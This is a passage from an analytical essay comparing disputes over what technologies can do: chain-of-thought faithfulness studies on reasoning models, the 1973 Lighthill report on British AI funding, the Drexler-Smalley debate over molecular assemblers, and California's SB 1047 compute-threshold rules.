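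Some of the sceptics' claims have held up better. Marcus had long argued that neural networks would need help from conventional, rule-based software, and many of the successful systems do have it. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, and Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, both told the magazine that ordinary programs often guide the models and check their output. A Google DeepMind system called AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The unit distance result counts against the claim that neural networks always need such help, though, because OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck indicated that the model had worked without Lean. Kambhampati's forecast was subtler and has held up well. In June 2025, he told Marcus that reasoning models learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches. On that view, the Apple researchers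 had found the point at which the 2025 models failed, and newer models would get further before failing.

In 2026, Bubeck called the Apple results "wrong" and blamed a training quirk that he said no longer affected models from GPT-5.5 onwards. He may be right about the newer models, but Quanta Magazine reports no retest that would show it, and Bubeck himself said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. Even if a 2026 model passed, that would not make the 2025 measurements wrong. Several independent groups found that the models of that time failed at eight disks.

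### Whether the written steps are the real ones

Mitchell and Kambhampati acknowledge the achievements. When the magazine asked Kambhampati about the unit distance result, he said, "We are in wondrous times." Mitchell said that reasoning models work, but that the text they produce is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside them and much of it can be removed without harm. Her group had found models doing well on visual analogy puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts.

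Quanta Magazine describes several experiments on whether models depend on the reasoning steps they write. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought under some conditions. In 2025, Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Even when trained only on correct steps, the model sometimes wrote invalid steps before reaching a correct solution. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions.

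These results are more troubling than the experiment in which readers identified the links between steps barely better than chance. That experiment tested people, but these results are about the models, and they suggest that even a perfect reader might not learn from the text how the model got its answer. They do not show that the text is useless. If up to 60% of the steps do almost nothing, at least 40% do something, and models that write out steps are more accurate than models that don't. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the extra text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, making the model more likely to retrieve something close to the right answer. This fits the results with dots and wrong steps well. It is harder to reconcile with a proof that nobody had written before, unless "retrieval" includes assembling familiar moves into a new argument. In that case, it is not obvious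 how retrieval differs from what mathematicians do.

Researchers ran many of these experiments on small or open models, and those the magazine interviewed accepted that the findings might not apply to the most advanced commercial ones. This is difficult to check because OpenAI has withheld the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models since introducing them in 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy.

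How much this matters depends on whether someone can check the answer by other means. Mitchell compared reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which scientists use without knowing quite how it works. Mathematicians can likewise check a proof. Such checks are often missing outside mathematics and programming, and Mitchell argued that people in those fields can trust an answer only if it is right for the right reason. Bubeck maintained that the model behind the unit distance result "is reasoning like a human would", and invited doubters to look at its published chain of thought. The version OpenAI had published was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

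## The Lighthill report of 1973 and British funding for AI

The Apple paper had no documented effect on policy, but an earlier sceptical assessment of AI was commissioned by the main funder of British university science, the Science Research Council (SRC). In 1971, when the SRC was receiving more and more applications for work on AI, its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an independent view of the field. Lighthill was famous for his research on fluid flow and said he had no previous acquaintance with AI. He described his survey as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, reports that Lighthill worked on it for 39 days and charged £12.60 a day. The SRC published the survey with four replies in a volume usually called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland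 and colleagues, 1973).

Much of British AI research was done in Edinburgh, in a department led by Donald Michie. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes a department already in trouble. The psychologist Richard Gregory had left in 1970, his former colleagues disagreed about administration and access to computers, and the university was considering moving Christopher Longuet-Higgins's group out of the department. The Edinburgh researchers also wanted a PDP-10, an expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used.

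### The bridge category

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, which aimed to replace people in particular tasks such as reading print, translating or assembling products. Category C used computers to model the central nervous system, so that biologists and psychologists could test their theories. He thought both had clear purposes and some respectable results.

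Category B covered most of what was left, including programs that played chess or stacked blocks. Lighthill said the B stood for both "building robots" and "bridge", because he thought this work was worth doing mainly for what it could contribute to the other two categories. He concluded that it was failing to contribute, and therefore doubted "the whole concept of AI as an integrated field of research".

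Lighthill's division of the field was boundary-work in Gieryn's sense. He assigned automation (A) to the engineers and brain models (C) to the life sciences, which left AI researchers with no subject on which they were the natural experts. The division also had practical consequences, because he wrote that A and C on their own would deserve completely separate research support and departments. He also speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the science.

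Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, aimed at finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether in animals or machines. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that the science of aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the study of bird flight, and that robots were likewise test equipment for a theory of intelligence. The American computer scientist John McCarthy made the same complaint more bluntly in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, where he wrote that the three categories had no place for the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving apart from both its applications and how living things do it.

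Lighthill probably took his map of the field from Michie, one of his targets. Agar found that Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell in his 1964 review of computing for the SRC, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Lighthill kept this layout but concluded that no such bridge existed.

The respondents had interests of their own. Michie and Sutherland worked at leading centres of AI, and both asked for a PDP-10 computer. Longuet-Higgins took Lighthill's side and suggested the name "cognitive science" for his own field, the study of thought with the help of computers. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label", too vague to have a policy about. But he warned that refusing AI all support would be as disastrous as giving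 it privileged access to money.

### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument was that AI researchers had underestimated the combinatorial explosion. If a program has n options at each step and must look r steps ahead, it has n^r paths to examine. The table shows how long a complete search would take on a computer that checks a million paths a second, both with ten options at each step and with a rule of thumb that cuts them to three.

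| Steps ahead | Ten options at each step | Three options at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 seconds | less than 0.001 seconds |
| 10 | 2.8 hours | 0.06 seconds |
| 15 | 32 years | 14 seconds |
| 20 | 3.2 million years | 58 minutes |

With ten options at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. This is why Lighthill wrote that the combinatorial explosion quickly cancels out gains in computing power. Rules of thumb (heuristics) help enormously but do not eliminate the problem. Even with three options at each step, a search 30 steps deep would take more than six years.

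Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but did not credit the machine for them. He argued that they depended on human knowledge of a particular subject, so the intelligence in a chess program was the programmer's and the computer contributed only speed and reliability. The program he most admired, Terry Winograd's, could hold a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table. Again he credited the programmer, calling Winograd's thesis a triumph of human intelligence, and he predicted that the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose any extension to a much wider subject. His conclusion depended partly on what he counted as part of the system, as in the later dispute over whether a model may use a code interpreter.

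McCarthy answered that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that heuristics were by definition ways to reduce it, though he regretted that some colleagues had briefly expected too much of general-purpose ones. Sutherland conceded that no solution was in sight for making a program devise its own heuristics, but he saw no proof that it was impossible. He called Lighthill's doubt about large bodies of knowledge "almost an act of faith". Both sides knew that the programs of 1972 could not cope with a wide range of subjects, and they disagreed mainly over whether later ones would.

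### The replies and a televised debate

Michie also attacked Lighthill's methods. The survey listed some fifty people as helpful, including McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other leading Americans, but Michie said Lighthill had only read these Americans' writings and never asked for their views. American researchers sent letters of protest to Flowers in May and June 1973.

That June, the BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, McCarthy and Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. The listing for the programme, *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, described Lighthill as "very pessimistic" about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers. In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy planned to ask why anyone should say that the field had failed after 25 years, when making machines as intelligent as people might take much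 longer. He also thought it might be more useful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist judge AI than to psychoanalyse the people who wanted to program intelligence.

The same notes list "legitimate beefs" against AI. McCarthy's main complaint was that too many researchers were satisfied with making a computer do something no machine had done before, and learned nothing general from it. Sutherland also thought Britain had produced little first-class basic work, and that much of its work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. Michie objected strongly. The report's opponents therefore agreed with much of its criticism, but argued for funding because basic research might still lead to discoveries.

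### What happened to the money

Popular histories treat the report as the start of the first "AI winter", a collapse of confidence and funding. Bushell calls its impact "seismic" and writes that money for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up. *The Early Days of the AISB* (Alonso, 2024), a history of the British AI society, calls the winter "rather mild". The SRC set up a standing AI panel in 1974, Edinburgh and Sussex started AI courses in 1974 and 1975, and Edinburgh staff, including Michie, kept receiving grants. The society's membership grew steadily.

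The panels and courses show that the field survived but not how much money it had, and neither Bushell nor Alonso gives yearly grant totals. However, Alonso notes that in 1972, before the report came out, an SRC panel on the future of computing had recommended at least one more major centre for machine intelligence. But the next big national effort began only after a review meeting in September 1982, which led to the AI part of the government's Alvey Programme. The report therefore seems to have done more to prevent expansion than to destroy what already existed.

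The field grew elsewhere. The historian Thomas Haigh notes that membership of SIGART, the AI group of the American-based Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. These figures are good evidence against a worldwide collapse but provide little information about British grants. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh dates the real winter to the end of a government-funded boom in the 1980s. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the winter metaphor more generally, arguing that AI is a bundle of technologies and that parts of it keep developing even when confidence is low.

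It is also doubtful that Lighthill changed the council's mind. Agar shows that the SRC gave Lighthill a steer before he wrote his apparently independent report, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Flowers had chosen a reviewer who was likely to distrust basic AI research. The report may still have mattered, because a council with doubts could now cite an eminent outsider who shared them. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill claimed that the report had also helped Edinburgh to reorganise, with the main AI work doing well and Michie moved "to the sidelines". He was defending his own record, but his claim fits the trouble that Bushell describes. The report's sceptical verdict seems to have served to justify the council's policy at least as much as it caused it.

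### An American precedent

To support his case, Lighthill cited a 1966 report by ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding for machine translation fell sharply after the report. Lighthill wrote that nothing since had undermined the committee's conclusion.

ALPAC had an easier question than Lighthill, because it could compare a product with the human translators who already did the same job. It still recommended support for computational linguistics as a science. Needham also separated the product from the research in his reply to Lighthill. He agreed that machine translation had been a technological failure, but denied that it had been intellectually worthless, because people working on it had learned early on that a program cannot finish analysing grammar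 before it begins on meaning. Lighthill judged the prospects of the research by the failure of the product, and thought the evidence was a bad sign for commercially valuable translation programs.

### How the forecasts fared

Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, so his forecasts are fairly easy to check. His most important one was right. He reported that most students of the subject thought a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge was unrealistic in the twentieth century, and none appeared. Scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000. They were exaggerating what AI could do, and their letters gave him some of his best material. Researchers still have an incentive to do this, and many of the 25 British AI specialists whom Galanos interviewed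 admitted that they often had to exaggerate a little to secure funds.

Lighthill also expected AI to split up as its parts moved closer to their applications, and for a while it did. Alonso records that British robotics researchers formed their own association in 1977 and that psychologists left for the new Cognitive Science Society in 1979.

Lighthill's judgements about particular abilities were less accurate. He wrote that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", and that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and shops sold dictation software. He had also found the best chess programs no better than an English county club player, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue won largely through very fast search and an evaluation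 function that people had helped to tune, which fitted Lighthill's account of how chess programs worked. The result was harder to reconcile with McCarthy's earlier claim that even master-level play would take more than better search.

Developments after 2000 counted against Lighthill's verdict. Today's language models use one general method to translate, write software and prove theorems, tasks that cover much of his category A. The mathematics of the combinatorial explosion has not changed, but a network trained on huge amounts of data can learn for itself which few options are worth considering, a problem for which Sutherland could see no solution in 1972. Lighthill had discussed neural networks under category C, as models of the brain, but they became the main technology of category A. Bushell notes a similar crossover in the career of Longuet-Higgins, whose later work on computer vision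 helped lay the foundations of image recognition.

This does not vindicate the programme that Michie was defending, because most AI researchers in 1973 were writing knowledge into their programs by hand, and different methods eventually succeeded. More money for Edinburgh might have led to those methods sooner, or it might have funded another decade of research on simplified table-top worlds.

### From "these systems cannot" to "this approach will not"

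Lighthill's judgement of the programs he examined was mostly sound. His forecast for the field also assumed that nobody would find a better way around the combinatorial explosion than human-written heuristics, and his only evidence for that was the disappointments of the previous 25 years. The assumption held for about as long as he claimed it would. But his forecast, which covered only the rest of the century, easily became a claim with no time limit about whether AI was a real subject at all.

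Lighthill's readers could help to fulfil his forecast. He told a funding body that category B would lose prestige and then money, while acknowledging that the body's decisions could strongly influence the British part of the field. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times as large, so those decisions could have little influence elsewhere. A British refusal to fund basic AI could show only whether Britain would take part, not whether the research would work.

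The SRC could have accepted every criticism of the existing programs and still kept its options open by following Sutherland's suggestions. He advised against spending a sum like £1 million at once, and proposed sending good young researchers to American laboratories, buying a compatible computer and supporting any capable individual for five to seven years. This approach would have been easy to reverse, as Collingridge later recommended for decisions made in ignorance. According to Alonso, Needham and a colleague told the council's successor in October 1982 that Lighthill had been right in 1973 but would be wrong now. Nine years had passed before anyone acted on the idea that his verdict could become outdated.

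The comparison with present disputes is limited because the SRC was deciding about research money, not safety. Danger barely came up in the symposium, apart from Longuet-Higgins's fear that automation developed without regard to cognitive science would "inflict multiple injuries on human society". A funder who wrongly doubts a technology loses some years of research and may slow the technology down, whereas a safety regulator who makes the same mistake doesn't slow it and leaves people unprotected when it arrives.

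## The Drexler-Smalley dispute over molecular machines

The Lighthill report was about research money, but a dispute thirty years later over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, was also about safety. The engineer K. Eric Drexler believed that people would eventually build machines that could assemble products molecule by molecule, and warned that such machines could do terrible damage. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, replied that nobody could ever build them. If Smalley was right, the public had no reason to fear the machines and the government had no need to prepare for them.

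### Assemblers that copy themselves

Drexler developed his ideas as a student at MIT in the late 1970s. *Small, but Determined* (Mody, 2004) describes him as a protégé of the space-travel visionary Gerard O'Neill and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. He presented his vision to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and gave the technical details in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis.

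Drexler's central idea was the molecular assembler, a device that would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. In an ordinary reaction, molecules collide at random, and the chemist relies on differences in their reactivity to get the right product. An assembler would determine where a new bond formed by carrying a molecule to a chosen site. Drexler pointed out that nature already has molecular machines of a kind, such as the ribosome, which links amino acids into proteins in living cells.

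A single assembler would be far too slow to be useful. In the *Scientific American* article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), Smalley imagined a device that placed a billion atoms a second. Thirty grams of a product might contain 6 × 10^23 atoms, so the device would need 6 × 10^14 seconds, or about 19 million years, to make it. But if the device consisted of a billion atoms, it could copy itself in a second, and each copy could do the same. After 60 doublings there would be 2^60 devices, about a billion billion, which together could make the 30 grams in less than a thousandth of a second. Even at the slower rate Drexler expected, about a million steps a second, copying would take only about 17 minutes and 60 doublings about 17 hours if each step added one atom.

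The danger came from the same growth. In a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler imagined artificial bacteria that could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this the "grey goo" scenario. Drexler still thought the technology was inevitable, and that its potential for abuse made it essential for the United States and its allies to pursue it vigorously. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, drafted safety guidelines that prohibited building replicators able to copy themselves in the natural environment.

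### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

By 2001, "nanotechnology" meant much more than Drexler's machines. In January 2000, President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a programme to coordinate federal nanoscale research. He proposed raising annual funding from $270 million to $495 million, according to *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* in Issues in Science and Technology. Smalley, who studied carbon nanotubes and had founded a company to commercialise them, had campaigned for such a programme. In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published a widely read essay in *Wired* about the dangers of self-replicating machines. Smalley worried that such speculation would make the field lose its public support.

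Smalley wrote in his article that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive. An atom's bonds depend on the positions of all the atoms around it, so a robot that inserted one atom would have to control the neighbouring atoms too. Smalley supposed that it would need a separate arm for each. The fingers on these arms must themselves be made of atoms, so they would not all fit in the space, about one nanometre across, where the reaction takes place. He called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, in which an atom would often bond to the finger holding it and the robot would be unable to release it in the right place. Smalley considered both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

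An interviewee in the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* used both nicknames for the objections in November 1997, more than two years before the initiative began. Smalley's interest in calming the public therefore does not explain where the objections came from.

Smalley was right that nearby atoms affect a reaction, but it doesn't follow that a machine needs a separate finger for each of them. Ribosomes have no such fingers, and they build proteins reliably. Drexler and seven colleagues made this point in a reply later in 2001. They accepted that sticking could spoil some reactions, but not that it would spoil all of them.

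### Four letters in a chemists' magazine

On December 1, 2003, the American Chemical Society's magazine, *Chemical & Engineering News*, published an exchange of four letters between Drexler and Smalley as its cover story. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange as a debate over whether assemblers are "physically possible".

The exchange began with an open letter that Drexler had posted on the Foresight Institute's website months earlier. Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He wrote that his assemblers would position reactive molecules, not individual atoms, and that like enzymes and ribosomes they "neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'". He suggested that Smalley feared for research funding, and warned that trying to calm the public with false claims of impossibility would cause a backlash. He asked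 for an independent scientific review and quoted Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

Smalley apologised for any offence and credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in the field. He took Drexler to have conceded that fingers could not place single atoms, and argued that placing molecules would be even harder because each contains several atoms to control. He read Drexler's comparison with enzymes to mean that assemblers would use something like one, and agreed that such a device could do precise chemistry. But enzymes, he wrote, work only in water, so they could not make anything unstable in water, and biology cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

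This reply rested partly on a misreading. Drexler had written that assemblers resemble enzymes in having no fingers, not that they would contain enzymes. He answered that his system would have no enzymes, no living cells and no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". He now described a desktop factory in which computers control conveyors and positioning devices. The smallest devices would join molecules, and larger ones would put the parts together. He argued that atoms stay attached to their neighbours as molecules react, so nothing else needs to hold them. The factory would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were in position, and chemical groups placed next to the reaction site could reproduce the effects of a solvent. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose another target. Drexler conceded that building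 the factory would take a coordinated effort in several stages, starting with molecular machines that work in liquid. But he called the belief that it was infeasible a "dangerous illusion", and said that failing to develop the technology would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

In the last letter, Smalley complained that Drexler had left real chemistry for a "pretend world" in which atoms go where a computer directs them. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. Reacting molecules have to pass through a particular series of arrangements, and in his view only something very like an enzyme could guide them. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of conditions and products would work reliably. He also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," and described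 reading 30 essays by schoolchildren in the Houston area. Nearly half of the writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them.

In 2001, Smalley argued that mechanical placement fails in principle. By the end of 2003, he allowed that a few reactions might work but doubted that there would be enough of them. This is a much weaker claim, and chemists could investigate it one reaction at a time. He also argued that Drexler implicitly agreed with him because Drexler had not provided a working strategy, but that is a bad argument.

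Drexler had retreated too. He could fairly say that he had never proposed atom-sized fingers, but the roaming replicators that Smalley attacked, and that had frightened the public, came from Drexler's own *Engines of Creation*. Drexler was now defending a desktop factory, which could still build more factories but would be much easier to contain than an artificial bacterium.

### Who could speak for nanotechnology

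In *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* (2004), Bueno argues that the two men were bound to talk past each other because their positions were incommensurable, meaning that there was no common standard for judging them. Drexler reasoned as an engineer and considered a device possible if it broke no known physical law, leaving its construction for later. Smalley, reasoning as a chemist, would not call a device possible without some idea of how to produce and control the reactions in a laboratory. Bueno notes that both believed nobody could build an assembler without suitable instruments, and he uses this to support Smalley's demand for detectable results. But needing instruments to build an assembler is different from needing them to show that one could exist.

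Bueno also overstates the gap between Drexler and Smalley, partly by repeating Smalley's misreading of the remark about enzymes. Drexler discussed side reactions, catalysis and transition-state theory in his reply, all of which are part of chemistry. Both men needed to know which reactions would work when a machine positioned the molecules, and they could have begun to find out through experiments.

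Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, ask how the debate came to take this form. They class *Chemical & Engineering News* among the "para-scientific" media, publications closely tied to scientific journals that also address other audiences. In their account, Drexler and Smalley used the magazine for boundary-work, in Gieryn's sense, and the magazine's staff used them in turn. The editors simplified many separate uncertainties about what nanotechnology could do into two opposing views.

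The feature supports this account. Its headline set the two men "for and against" assemblers, and the format left no room for the view that mechanical chemistry might work for some products and not for others. Smalley had the last word, and he asked the readers, who were chemists, to help him reassure the children. By contrasting "real chemistry" with a "pretend world", he placed Drexler outside science. Drexler described the problem as systems engineering, a subject on which a chemist had no special authority. The Foresight Institute also tried to use the exchange, announcing in *Smalley/Drexler debate MNT in C&E News cover story* that Smalley had failed to defend national policy.

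The scientists had the stronger position. In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) studied the field from 1986 to 2005 through interviews, newsletters, congressional hearings and news reports. They treat the exchange as a sign that scientists had pushed the futurists to the margins. Futurists first got politicians and the public excited about the idea, and scientists then applied the name "nanotechnology" to existing research in several disciplines. The excitement helped the scientists but also left their field more open to outside influence, and boundary-work could only partly protect it. In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) accused the leaders of a "funding coalition" of trying to exclude his vision because they feared that public concern would interfere with their funding. Drexler was not neutral, but Baum also reports that Smalley thought talk of danger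 threatened public support.

### The act of 2003 and the missing study

Kaplan and Radin credit the para-scientific media with influencing policy, but the magazine exchange came too late to shape the main American law on the subject. The House of Representatives debated the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* on November 20, 2003, and it became law on December 3, two days after the exchange appeared. Smalley's earlier article and Drexler's open letter came out early enough to influence the Act, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

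Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years, including just under $25 million for the Environmental Protection Agency. It also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the "technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly". An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's name for his goal. Chemists had already achieved self-assembly, in which molecules form a structure without a machine to place them, so a 2004 commentary in The New Atlantis argued that the change had made the study useless. The commentary, sympathetic to Drexler, also reports that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed.

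This is the best evidence of influence in the case, but it concerns lobbying by an industry group rather than the persuasiveness of Smalley's chemistry. By saying "never," Smalley gave the industry a respectable reason to oppose the study, but the account doesn't show that he took part in the lobbying.

Congress had not decided that the machines were impossible either. In the House debate, Representative Michael Burgess looked forward to moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Legislators had dropped the question of whether anyone could build the machines, but the act still required a study of responsible development that would cover self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI.

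### What the National Research Council found

The National Research Council's committee held a workshop in February 2005 and decided to consider the broader question anyway. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), found that self-assembly could produce materials and devices of moderate complexity. More complex products are difficult because simple self-assembly cannot correct errors. Small error rates add up, as they did in the language models' long lists of moves. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of joining wrongly, a product with a million parts would come out perfect about 37% of the time, and one with ten million parts about once in 22,000 attempts.

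The committee supported neither man's view of the more ambitious machines. Some of the experiments it described count against Smalley's claim of a fundamental barrier. Researchers had used a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose tip can move single atoms, to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Others had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The committee also noted that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment, which undermines Smalley's generalisation about enzymes. But the atom-placing experiments were slow and very difficult, and nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas behind Drexler's factories. The committee concluded that the speed, error rates and range of reactions that such systems might reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who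 could produce experimental demonstrations.

The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovski's 1903 study of rocket travel and to recent designs for a space elevator. Rockets reached space about half a century after Tsiolkovski wrote, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison favours neither side. The Foresight Institute was encouraged by the review and titled its notice *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The title described the committee's advice fairly, but the committee had not endorsed molecular manufacturing as a goal. Nobody has yet built one of Drexler's factories, which is consistent with both Smalley's "never" and Drexler's view that uncoordinated research projects would not be enough.

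### From replicators to nanoparticles

Meanwhile, government research on risk was turning to the more immediate question of whether very small particles are toxic. Federal agencies set up a working group on the environmental and health implications of nanotechnology. In the 2005 fiscal year, the Environmental Protection Agency redirected its nanotechnology resources to the toxicity of nanomaterials. The National Research Council attributes these changes to better coordination under the national initiative.

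Smalley's attack on the idea of replicators may have helped make toxicity the respectable kind of risk, but the fact that the two happened at about the same time is weak evidence for that. There was also a simpler reason to focus on toxicity. According to The New Atlantis, sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers already used simple forms of nanotechnology, so people were coming into contact with products that toxicologists could test. Studying these products first made sense even if Drexler was right about assemblers, as long as officials didn't treat it as a reason to stop watching for progress towards them.

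### Comparing assemblers with AI

In both nanotechnology and AI, judgements about feasibility affect funding and decide whether people take a distant danger seriously. But while Smalley spoke for researchers who already had public money and stood to lose it if the public became frightened, AI companies often benefit when people believe their systems are powerful, even if that power also sounds dangerous.

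A more important difference is that Drexler and Smalley had no machine to test, so they had to argue from calculations, comparisons with living cells and a few experiments on single reactions. In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, anyone could test the models, and within a year newer ones had exceeded some of the sceptics' forecasts. Judgements about what AI can't do therefore need checking far more often than judgements about assemblers.

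The contrast is weaker for AI systems that do not exist yet. Predictions about machines that far surpass people in every field depend heavily on theory, as Drexler's did. But AI forecasters can at least measure how quickly present systems are improving, while Drexler had no early assembler to measure.

Skeptics of the more extreme warnings about AI can fairly point out that a frightening machine may violate no known law of physics and attract serious attention for years, yet still not be built. They can also ask for the kind of experiments the National Research Council wanted, which would connect a long-term prediction to something measurable now. People who take the warnings seriously can reply that a Nobel laureate's "never" went well beyond the evidence, and that an industry group lobbied against a study that might have tested that claim. Neither side can use the case to prove that experts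 wrongly dismissed a danger or that the danger was imaginary, because the absence of assemblers so far does not show whether anyone could build one.

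## California's frontier AI bills and the demand for evidence, 2024 to 2025

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to regulate AI models that did not exist yet. Supporters expected those models soon, and legislators could examine the ones that came just before them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, and exactly a year later he signed a milder one by Wiener, SB 53. Opponents of SB 1047 said that nobody had shown the models to be dangerous. This and their other main objections did not depend on whether AI models really reason, and the dispute became about how much evidence a government needs before it makes a rule.

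### Which models SB 1047 covered

SB 1047 relied on a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the amount of computation used to train a model. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models that were fine-tuned (trained further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The smallest computer cluster the bill regulated, capable of 10^20 operations a second, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical top speed.

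A developer can estimate these figures before training starts, and two people who disagree about whether a model will reason can still agree on the count. Legislators relied on the figures more heavily as the bill developed. An early draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, included an alternative test based on what people could reasonably expect of a model, but the final text left it out. Drafts also let developers avoid most of the duties by certifying that a model would have no hazardous capabilities, but they had to do so before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and the committee's amendments removed the exemption in June. The final bill used the amount of computation to determine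 which developers had to run tests, which were meant to show whether a model was dangerous.

The Assembly committee acknowledged that computation is a crude measure of danger. It estimated that the most advanced models then available had used about a tenth of the threshold, and judged it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a catastrophe. It also thought that models above the threshold might prove harmless, and that a model well below it might one day be dangerous.

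Fine-tuning was a harder problem. The original developer would remain responsible for altered copies of a model until somebody else had used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune them. But OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's training had used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore alter a safe model with far less computation than would make them legally responsible for it.

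The cost condition would also have weakened the bill over time. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost $100 million. If the price halved, the same model would cost $50 million, and the bill would cover only models trained with more than twice as much computation. A state agency could have changed the computation threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

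Developers of covered models would have had to protect them from theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut down every copy under their control. Before releasing a model, they would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's examples included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Developers could not have released a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

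### The arguments over the bill

Supporters of SB 1047 could argue for it without showing that existing models could cause a catastrophe. Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Assembly committee that the covered models did "not yet publicly exist" but would probably emerge soon. Wiener said that society had a history of waiting for technology to do harm and then "wringing our hands", according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers, supported Wiener.

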